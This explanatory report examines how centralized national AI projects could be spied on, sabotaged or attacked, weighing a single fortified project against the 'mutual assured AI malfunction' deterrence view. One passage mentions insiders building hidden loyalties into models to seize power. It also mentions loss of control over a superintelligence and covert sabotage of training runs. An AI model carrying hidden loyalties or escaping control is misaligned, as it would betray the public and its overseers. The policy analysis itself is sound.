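# The vulnerability of centralized AI projects to espionage, sabotage and attack

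## What concentrating AI development puts at risk

A centralized AI project puts most of a country's computing power, staff and secrets for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) under one organization, usually at one or a few sites. The United States currently has no such project. Several companies compete there, each with its own researchers, and some rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers. A merged project might move faster because it could use all its chips and people for one purpose, and a government could guard it more closely than it guards a handful of private firms. But it would also give a rival state a single organization to spy on, infiltrate or attack.

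Spies can copy a project's secrets without disrupting it. Sabotage is deliberate damage short of open military attack, by hackers, insiders or agents. A kinetic strike is a physical attack with drones, missiles or bombs. The most serious of these threats to a project depends on what the project consists of and how much of it is in one place.

### The parts of a frontier project

Training a frontier model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, which can take hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, measured in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* defines this unit as the combined peak speed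 of a set of chips divided by the speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. "Compute" means the chips and chip-hours available to train and run models.

The chips sit in a data center, along with the power lines or turbines that feed them, backup generators, cooling equipment, and network links fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one model. A gigawatt-scale campus draws about a billion watts, as much as a large power station produces. If the power or cooling fails, even undamaged chips stop working.

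A centralized AI project produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies that file can run the model. The research ideas that went into the model (training methods, design choices and the record of what failed) are also at risk, as are the people who had them.

These parts are vulnerable in different ways. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The owner can also keep spare copies, which makes the weights hard to destroy. Stolen weights are worth most to someone who already has a lot of hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that even when anyone may download a model's weights, running the model at scale takes specialized compute that most actors cannot afford. A rival state with large data centers can afford it. Ideas leak even more easily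 than weights, since a useful one may fit on a page or in a researcher's memory, and the owner cannot take it back.

Staff can leave, and rivals can recruit, pressure or harm them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that when Meta shifted sharply toward frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. A project that employed most of a country's leading researchers would have few others to hire if it lost them.

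Hardware faces nearly the opposite risk. Nobody can steal a data center unnoticed, but an attacker can wreck one, and the owner has no backup copy. The buildings are easier to replace than the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Existing factories still produce many chips, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the largest site in the world holds. A government that lost such a site could in principle replace its chips from a few months' output, if it was willing to take chips that other customers had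 ordered.

### How much sits at one site

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these as the five largest AI data centers by compute. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, generally within 10 kilometers.

| Site | Hardware owner | Power capacity for computing hardware | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
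| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power figures. The figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about an 80% chance that any one of them is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A big site also doesn't necessarily serve one big training run, since operators can divide it among many jobs and customers.

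Epoch AI put the chips sold worldwide by the third quarter of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents and found that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 42 million by the autumn of 2026. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By this rough arithmetic, Colossus 2 would hold about 3.5% of the world's AI compute and 5% of America's, and the five sites together would hold about 16% of America's.

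An attacker who destroyed the world's largest AI data center today would remove perhaps a twentieth of US compute, but a single developer could lose a much larger share of its own. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's running total. Its main user was Anthropic, which had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in all, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The campus therefore held around two fifths of Anthropic's compute. A national project built around a single campus would put the country in a similar position.

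The largest sites are also growing a little faster than the world's total stock of AI compute. In March 2025 the leading system used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By October 2026 the capital cost of New Carlisle had reached $39.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's stock. If both trends held, the largest site's share of the total would rise by roughly a quarter each year. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

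Chinese sites are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 5.5% of Colossus 2's compute, and perhaps 2% of China's AI compute. China's total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, half the customs-based estimate. The Explorer's figure leaves out smuggled chips, which supply roughly a third of China's compute by another Epoch AI estimate.

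### Owners, places and secrets

"Concentrated" can refer to who owns the hardware, where it is located, or how many places and people hold the secrets. AI development is often concentrated in one of these senses but not in another.

Ownership of AI compute is already highly concentrated, but its location is much less so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's list of 99 large sites includes 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and others as far away as Malaysia. One owner can have many sites, and one developer can train a model across several of them. According to Kryś and colleagues, xAI trained Grok 3 on compute in one place, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers and coordinated the whole run.

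Secrets may be more or less concentrated than developers or chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and others, and in 2026 it took over all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. To run a model on rented chips, a company has to load the weights onto them, so one developer's most valuable file may be in buildings owned by several other companies. A country could instead scatter its chips widely but allow the weights of its best model into only two or three buildings, though it then couldn't run that model at the other sites.

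If a single owner took over all the frontier AI developers in the US, their computing would at first still be spread across many sites. The five leading US developers used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. That was over a third of the compute running worldwide at the time, and enough to fill about twelve campuses the size New Carlisle was then. The new owner would have to decide whether to keep the existing sites or build toward a few very large ones.

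### Theft against destruction

That decision involves a trade-off, which a simple calculation shows. Suppose a project has n sites, each with a full copy of the weights and an equal share of the chips, and that an attacker who tries to breach a site succeeds with probability p, independently of the other sites.

A thief needs only one copy. The theft fails only if all n sites hold out, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the thief succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker who wants to destroy the whole project has to succeed everywhere, and the probability of that is pⁿ. With p at 30%, the results are:

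| Number of sites | Chance that a thief gets a copy | Chance that an attacker destroys every site | Average share of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% | 30% |

Going from one site to ten makes theft close to certain and total destruction close to impossible. The average loss stays the same because each site still faces a 30% risk. But the country will usually lose a few sites, instead of everything or nothing as it would with one, and the chance of losing six or more is about 5%. To bring the risk of theft back down to 30%, the project would have to cut the chance of a breach at each site to about 3.5%.

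These figures depend heavily on the assumption that breaches are independent. Sites under one organization tend to share software and procedures, so a flaw at one may exist at all of them. If every breach came through a shared flaw, the number of sites would make no difference, and the chances of theft and of total destruction would both stay at 30%. Even a 1% chance of a flaw that let an attacker disable all ten sites at once would raise the risk of total loss to about 1%, more than a thousand times the figure in the table. Extra sites protect well against missiles, which hit one place at a time, but less well against hackers.

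If ten sites share the defense budget of one, each will have fewer guards, fewer air defenses and less attention from security staff. If this raised the chance of a breach at each site from 30% to 50%, theft would be almost certain and the average loss would rise to half the chips, although the chance of losing all ten sites would still be only 0.1%.

Merging AI projects may also give attackers a stronger motive. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one merged project with several separate ones (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more resources to spend on each. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some of the ways to get in also increase with the number of people and buildings,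 whoever employs them, so a big enough project could be easier to enter than the several it replaced. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but does not claim to know whether that outweighs the stronger motive to try. In the calculation, p therefore depends partly on what attackers choose to do, and merging projects may raise it.

The table also equates losing three of ten sites with losing 30% of the project, which is reasonable for chips that serve customers or run separate experiments but not for a single training run that needs every site at once. Such a run stops if any site fails, so with ten sites, a saboteur who only wants to interrupt it has the same 97% chance of success as a thief, unless the developer can carry on without the missing site. The theft calculation assumes that each site holds a copy of the model, and this is also true of the usual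 way to spread training over distance. Kryś and colleagues describe that method as training several copies of the model side by side and synchronizing them at intervals, which means each training site has a copy.

Proposals for dealing with these risks fall into four groups. Some would build a single project and fortify it against both spies and missiles. Advocates of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would leave large projects open to sabotage, so that any country seeking AI dominance expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. Others would rely on restraint and reassurance to give rivals less reason to attack. Supporters of dispersal would spread chips, staff and production across enough places that no single loss is decisive.

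## The case for one fortified project

The proposal for a single fortified project owes most to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence" (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work). According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essay to alert American leaders, much as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet threat.

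In his account, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies could stay in private hands. They might form a joint venture with the government and deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He presented this as a forecast, but he also thought the alternatives were worse.

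### Why private labs might not stop state spies

The argument starts with the risk of theft. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs' unpublished training methods could become as valuable to a country that obtained them as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. US export controls perhaps triple what Chinese labs pay for computing. On these figures, leaked methods would help Chinese labs more than the controls hinder them. His estimate of the methods' value extrapolates from past gains in efficiency, and they would be worth much less to a rival that could develop them itself. Model weights would matter more later on, because a rival that stole a model capable of doing AI research could immediately run it on its own chips, and the American lead would disappear.

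Companies have weak incentives to prevent this. If strict security slows a lab by 10%, the lab loses ground to its domestic competitors, while most of the benefit goes to the country.

As a rough illustration, suppose the US leads China by 12 months and a successful theft would erase the whole lead. If stricter security slows the project to 90% speed for two years, the US loses 2.4 months of its lead and keeps 9.6. If China has an 80% chance of stealing everything under present security, the expected lead is only 2.4 months, and the slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts that chance to anything below 75%. If the chance is now only 30%, stricter security has to bring it below 12.5%. The case for accepting delay is therefore strong if present security is very poor, but much weaker if it is mediocre.

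A regulator could impose the same slowdown on every lab without merging them. But Aschenbrenner also doubted that companies could defend themselves even if they tried. He cited a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash program on security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner concluded that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project."

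One unnamed expert is thin evidence, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a compatible finding from the research organization RAND that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government assistance. But needing government assistance is a weaker requirement than needing a merger. In the talk *Security*, a leader of a task force of about 40 people from across the industry explained that it wants to give separate US labs the option of Security Level 5, the highest security standard, within three years.

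### What a government could add

A government can investigate staff far more closely than an employer can, and it can threaten them with prison for leaking. Its intelligence agencies know how foreign states break into computer systems. Aschenbrenner wanted these agencies to test the project's defenses continually, and he wanted data centers that were disconnected from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to quit. *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his essay, adds that the US would have to protect the data centers against sabotage or attack. Companies can hire guards, but they can't provide air defense or threaten to retaliate as a state can.

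Merging the labs should make this protection cheaper. Five labs that each met the standard would need five vetting systems and five counterintelligence teams, all staffed from the same small pool of specialists, while a single project would need only one larger version of each. A single project could also limit who has access to which secrets. By Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but perhaps only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

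The saving shrinks once the project deploys its models. Aschenbrenner's standard covers the data centers that run finished models as well as those that train them. A model that serves a large part of the economy has to run in many buildings, and each would need the same protection. A project could keep its best model in one or two places and sell only weaker ones, but it would give up revenue, and the public would lose much of the benefit.

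### The Commission's proposal

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national project the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

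The recommendation contains two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating," the highest priority in the US defense supply system, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first. The measures would speed up development, but they wouldn't protect it or require it to take place in one organization or at one site.

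### What the Gladstone investigators found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, provided much more detailed evidence about security in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data center executives. In November 2024 they inspected an AI data center worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

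These estimates come from a handful of people, and the published version blacks out the details that outsiders would need to check them. One of the operators said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive forms of the attack. The long repair time is harder to fix. Many critical components have waiting lists of several years, so even minor damage could stop work for months. Harris and Harris expected special government powers to shorten the wait considerably, so the Commission's DX rating could help protect a project after all. Keeping spare parts on site would also help, regardless of who owned the building.

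The report recommends a new gigawatt-scale data center with security designed in from the start, because owners can't easily add it later. Even a new site would be vulnerable, because American data centers depend on Chinese factories for many electrical parts, and a hostile manufacturer can tamper with parts before delivery. A former intelligence official told the authors that the only guaranteed defense was to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. Moving that production to the US or its allies would take years, so a government that started its project in a crisis would have to choose between waiting and building with parts it didn't trust. The authors suggest starting now with prototypes as small as a single chip, which experts could attack and improve before anyone built a full site.

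Harris and Harris want defenses good enough that an attacker cannot get in without revealing who sent it, so that the US can credibly threaten to retaliate. They do not expect any site to be impregnable. On this view, fortification works partly by deterrence and would do little against a rival willing to be identified.

The authors' most worrying scenario combines theft with sabotage. An American lab gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies copy what they need, and China then quietly disrupts the lab while its own companies finish the work. An attacker that already has a copy gives up little by damaging the original, which is a good reason to protect a project against both threats together. They think this danger makes the present American advantage illusory: "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose."

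### Whether a lead would buy caution

Aschenbrenner valued a lead because a country could give up part of it to make superintelligence safe. He thought one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for that work, while one or two months would leave none. A merged project could decide to wait, whereas competing labs would each have to trust the others before slowing down.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, comparing one Western project with several, accept that a larger lead would make it easier to slow down later. But it is unclear whether merging would enlarge the lead. Pooling all the compute would speed up American work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. China might respond by merging its own labs, and might also try harder to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where nearly all the chips come from. A government that had justified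 the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically difficult to stop when stopping mattered most.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but proposes ways to make a pause possible. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to refuse new training runs, and the project would agree in advance which dangers would require it to halt. It would also prepare for sabotage, stolen weights and military threats, and keep the option of abandoning the race. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that without such arrangements, a careless or insecure central project could harm national security more than the present system does.

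Hadshar and Davidson weigh the stronger defenses of a single project against the stronger motive to steal from it. They argue that such a project would probably do more to keep weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, a distinction that the case for fortification tends to miss. China has some of the most capable spies, and a merger would give it the strongest reason to use them. The US government could also supply or require good security at several separate projects.

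Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging AI projects, mainly because it would concentrate power. There would be no rival lab with the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI, since the project would have no competitor to take its customers. A small group that controlled the only project could more easily seize control of the country, for instance by building hidden loyalties into the models. Aschenbrenner also fears a seizure of power, but by the heads of private companies, and he trusts elected governments, courts and the military chain of command to prevent it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules written for a project would hold once it became very powerful.

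Forethought calls this conclusion a best guess and lists what would change it, including evidence that a merged project could achieve adequate security while separate ones could not. Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no lab has yet used the full set of defenses Aschenbrenner describes against a determined state.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the view that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. A government that wants to be closely involved can sign contracts with several companies, as it does for weapons.

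### Whether a merger would attract more attacks

A government takeover could draw more hostile attention than private labs do. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay published in July 2024, argues more broadly that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. Rivals would find a national program to win a decisive military advantage harder to ignore than a company's product launch. Harris and Harris want the project to help disrupt similar projects abroad, which would give rivals another reason for alarm.

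Supporters reply that the leading labs are already prime targets. Harris and Harris believe that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US labs. They rely largely on interviews with unnamed insiders, one of whom described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. Some of the evidence is public, including an attempt by Chinese hackers to trick OpenAI employees into giving them access. If spies are already inside, leaving the labs as they are would not avoid hostile attention, and their defenses would be weaker than those of a fortified project.

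The reply is convincing about espionage but less so about destruction. A rival that can copy American work has some reason to let the work continue. If a fortified project shut the spies out, the rival would lose that benefit and might turn to sabotage or missiles. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that the race would bring a limited period in which states had a strong incentive to disable enemy clusters (large groups of linked chips) before the leader pulled permanently ahead. He also thought in 2024 that China had not yet begun its most extreme espionage efforts. Attacks could therefore become much worse than the labs have experienced, and an announced merger is one event that might cause this.

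### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The United States had not merged its AI labs by early December 2026. The president might be able to do something similar under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the supply of essential goods and require companies to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a government could use the act to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, without formally nationalizing any company. People disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

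The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its first 278 research projects were spread across 342 institutions, and universities led 168 of them, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the total had reached 297 projects by October 2026.

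AI companies contribute to Genesis while continuing to compete. In October 2026, eleven of them promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total is about 6% of the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Genesis plans a shared national platform, which could make it easier to pool resources later, but it does not bring the labs' staff, model weights or main data centers under one organization.

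President Trump has also named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

China also has several competing labs. Its government subsidizes AI, chips, batteries and robotics, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In early 2025 China announced AI investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion. Harris and Harris, who cite the state-owned Bank of China for the figure, suggested that this could be a first move toward a coordinated national effort. But financing a whole industry is very different from putting its chips and researchers under one organization.

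Calls for more government control continue, though not always for Aschenbrenner's reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. That argument is about ownership, and a government could own the technology while leaving the hardware spread across the country. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such proposals and argues that every major technological revolution prompts similar ones. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND now favors preserving several options over betting on a single path to superintelligence. Its strategy calls for overhauling the country's existing security institutions, improving the monitoring of AI development at home and abroad, and preparing emergency plans for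 the government.

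## The case for leaving large projects open to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers the same kind of national project and concludes that rivals would wreck it before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it should discourage countries from bidding for AI dominance. It recommends that governments preserve this standoff, which means leaving their largest AI projects open to attack.

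China's progress was one reason they published when they did. In a March 2025 interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that the previous year's Manhattan Project proposals had assumed the US had a large lead and would build superintelligence first, then tell other countries what to do. By early 2025 the race looked much closer, and a rival that is only slightly behind still has time to interfere.

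### Why rivals would attack

The authors picture the proposed project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers and openly devoted to superintelligence. They expect satellites to spot it easily. Hendrycks added in the interview that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. China would then know roughly what the US was building and where, and the authors think it would attack before the project was finished.

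A rival state would have a motive to sabotage a US superintelligence project whether or not it expected the project to go well. If the US built superintelligence and kept control of it, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist effectively. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI might undermine this by helping one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or design defenses that could intercept any missiles that survived a first strike. If the US lost control of the system, every country would be in danger, including those that had stayed out of the race.

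Suppose China assigns a loss of 100 to a US superintelligence, whether or not the US can control it. Its expected loss is then 100, however likely it thinks American engineers are to control the system. But suppose the US persuades China that a controlled superintelligence would mean a loss of only 10, perhaps because China would share the benefits. If China also puts the chance of control at 90%, its expected loss falls to 19. An attack with an expected loss of 50 for China would make sense in the first case but not in the second.

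In the interview, Hendrycks said states might accept superintelligence if its builders clearly shared the benefits or if several countries developed it together, though he expected that only much later. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that promises alone would not be enough. They doubt that an American promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia, for example.

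The danger is greatest if AI progress speeds up sharply near the end. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt described a competitor about six months behind the United States. A gap of that size would be tolerable in most fields, but if AI starts to improve much faster beyond a certain level, the follower may never catch up. Schmidt thought the follower would then have to consider bombing the leader's data centers.

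The authors call the most likely cause of such a jump "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems that build their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a lab with 200 researchers that runs 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. In theory, the AI researchers would do the work of 10 million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. The real gain would be smaller because they would all need chips for their experiments, but even a small fraction of that theoretical gain could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

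### The escalation ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes five ways to act against a rival's AI project, in order of severity. The mildest is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing. Spying does no damage, but without it a government cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Hendrycks thinks China hardly needs to spy more, because American AI work is "basically an open book." He wants US agencies to get better at spying on projects abroad.

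The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with training so that the finished model is worse than its developers expected. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. A developer might well blame its own mistakes for the failure. That would keep tension low, but the sabotage would then not serve as a warning.

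An overt cyberattack openly disables a data center or the power and cooling it needs. A kinetic strike is the next step in escalation. "Superintelligence Strategy" says some leaders would consider one if everything else had failed, but Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" for a state with good enough cyber tools. His view assumes that a cyberattack can stop a project for long enough to matter.

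The most severe option is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Fortifying a data center doesn't protect against this, because even a country with an invulnerable AI project would still have ports, satellites and an economy to lose.

An escalation ladder is meant to give the other side a chance to stop at each rung, which works only if both sides know the rungs beforehand. Otherwise, a government that finds foreign hackers in its power system could mistake a warning about one AI project for the start of a war.

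### Nuclear deterrence and the ABM Treaty

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Missile defenses threatened that balance, because a country that thought it could block a weakened retaliation might be tempted to attack. So in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed to limit their defenses to two sites each, later cut to one. The authors want similar understandings that no country will fortify giant AI data centers.

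MAIM would deter differently from MAD. Under MAD, a state threatens terrible punishment after an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, it threatens to make a rival's project fail, which they call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who did it, since the builder loses the project either way. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But a preemptive attack usually means a response to an attack believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack stops a rival from becoming stronger later. The Iranian comparison fits prevention better. Calling the sabotage preemption assumes that a nearly finished superintelligence is already an imminent threat.

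When the prize is large, the threat of sabotage deters a project only if sabotage is very likely to succeed. Suppose a project costs C and would be worth V to the country that completed it, and rivals stop it with probability q. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − q)V is greater than C, so the threat deters only if q is above 1 − C/V. Rivals would need more than a 90% chance of stopping a project worth 10 times its cost, and more than a 99% chance if it were worth 100 times its cost.

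On these figures, a modest improvement in defenses that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 99.5% to 95% would make the more valuable project worth attempting. This is the best argument for the authors' view that fortification is destabilizing. It also explains why the top of the escalation ladder matters even if nobody wants to reach it. If every act of sabotage also brought other losses as large as the prize, the 99% threshold would fall to about 50%, but MAIM would then rest partly on threats of punishment, as MAD did.

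The authors also think fortification is impractical, because they expect burying a huge data center to be slow and extremely expensive. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that keeping out a superpower's spies would take many years and make American labs less competitive. By his account, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at those labs. Dismissing them would badly hurt the work, as would requiring everyone to hold a security clearance or move to a desert. Aschenbrenner proposed much the same move and thought the security was worth the drawbacks.

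Hendrycks and his coauthors want better security mainly against terrorists, criminals and disloyal insiders. They consider Security Level 5, the standard meant to keep out states, much less urgent. This leaves China able to see what American labs are doing, which they regard as stabilizing because a government that can watch a project has less reason to assume the worst about it.

Leaving American projects open to sabotage also lets China steal the work before disrupting it, the combination that Harris and Harris feared most. MAIM addresses this problem only if the US can do the same to China. If American labs are easy to penetrate and Chinese labs are not, only China can count on being able to stop its rival.

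Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat hardening as evidence of hostile intent. In their view, a country that fortifies its project while refusing inspections and ignoring milder sabotage would leave little doubt about its aims. Refusing inspections is better evidence than fortification, because guards, staff vetting and isolated networks also keep out criminals, and a government may strengthen its defenses simply because it expects an attack. The United States similarly cited other threats when it withdrew in 2002 from the ABM Treaty, under which rivals had agreed to stay vulnerable to each other and had done so for 30 years. It said that it needed defenses against terrorists and smaller hostile states.

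### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Several of the paper's recommendations are meant to keep any sabotage limited. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other and agree on red lines, the activities that would provoke a response. They would develop cyberattacks against AI projects as an alternative to missiles. They would also build large data centers far from cities.

That last proposal adapts a Cold War idea called city avoidance, under which each side aimed its weapons at the other's military bases rather than its cities. An attack on a data center's power supply could black out a nearby city, and the residents would see it as an attack on them. Colossus 2, the largest AI site in the world, is in Memphis. A remote site would protect cities only if it had its own power plant, since damage can spread a long way through a shared grid. The proposal is compatible with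 the paper's criticism of a desert compound, because that criticism is about the compound's purpose, a bid for dominance.

The proposal would also allow sabotage of data centers that are building superintelligence, but not of those providing ordinary AI services, such as answering customers' questions. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, since the same chips can do both jobs and operators can switch between them. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give governments a reason to let inspectors in and show that their data centers are harmless.

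Inspectors might steal what they see, so the authors suggest that an AI system could do some of the inspecting. It would examine a project's code on site and report a single bit of information, whether the project complied with the rules. Both governments would have to trust the system, and it could not check undeclared sites. In 2025 the authors called such systems speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja thought later work on verification was promising but still at an early stage, and they also listed technology that confirms where chips are.

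Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. Its members let each other's unarmed surveillance planes fly over their territory because they thought less secrecy would make everyone safer. Those flights could reveal tanks and airfields, whereas an AI inspection would have to reveal what software was running inside a building.

All of this depends on governments that can weigh consequences. Terrorists have no data centers or cities to lose, so the authors want to keep advanced chips away from them. They propose records of who owns each chip, physical inspections, and stricter enforcement against smuggling. They think rival powers could cooperate on this, much as the US benefits when Russia keeps track of its own nuclear material.

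### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM combines a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, and are already approaching such a standoff. The recommendation is that they should keep their projects vulnerable so that the standoff lasts. Someone could accept either one and reject the other.

There was little direct evidence for the forecast in 2025. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later. He did not think Chinese officials were discussing MAIM at the time, but he expected them to reach the same conclusions as AI became more prominent. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military hackers don't need convincing about superintelligence, because they already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake. This is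 a good reason to expect spying and covert sabotage, but weaker evidence that a president would order an open attack on a nuclear-armed country.

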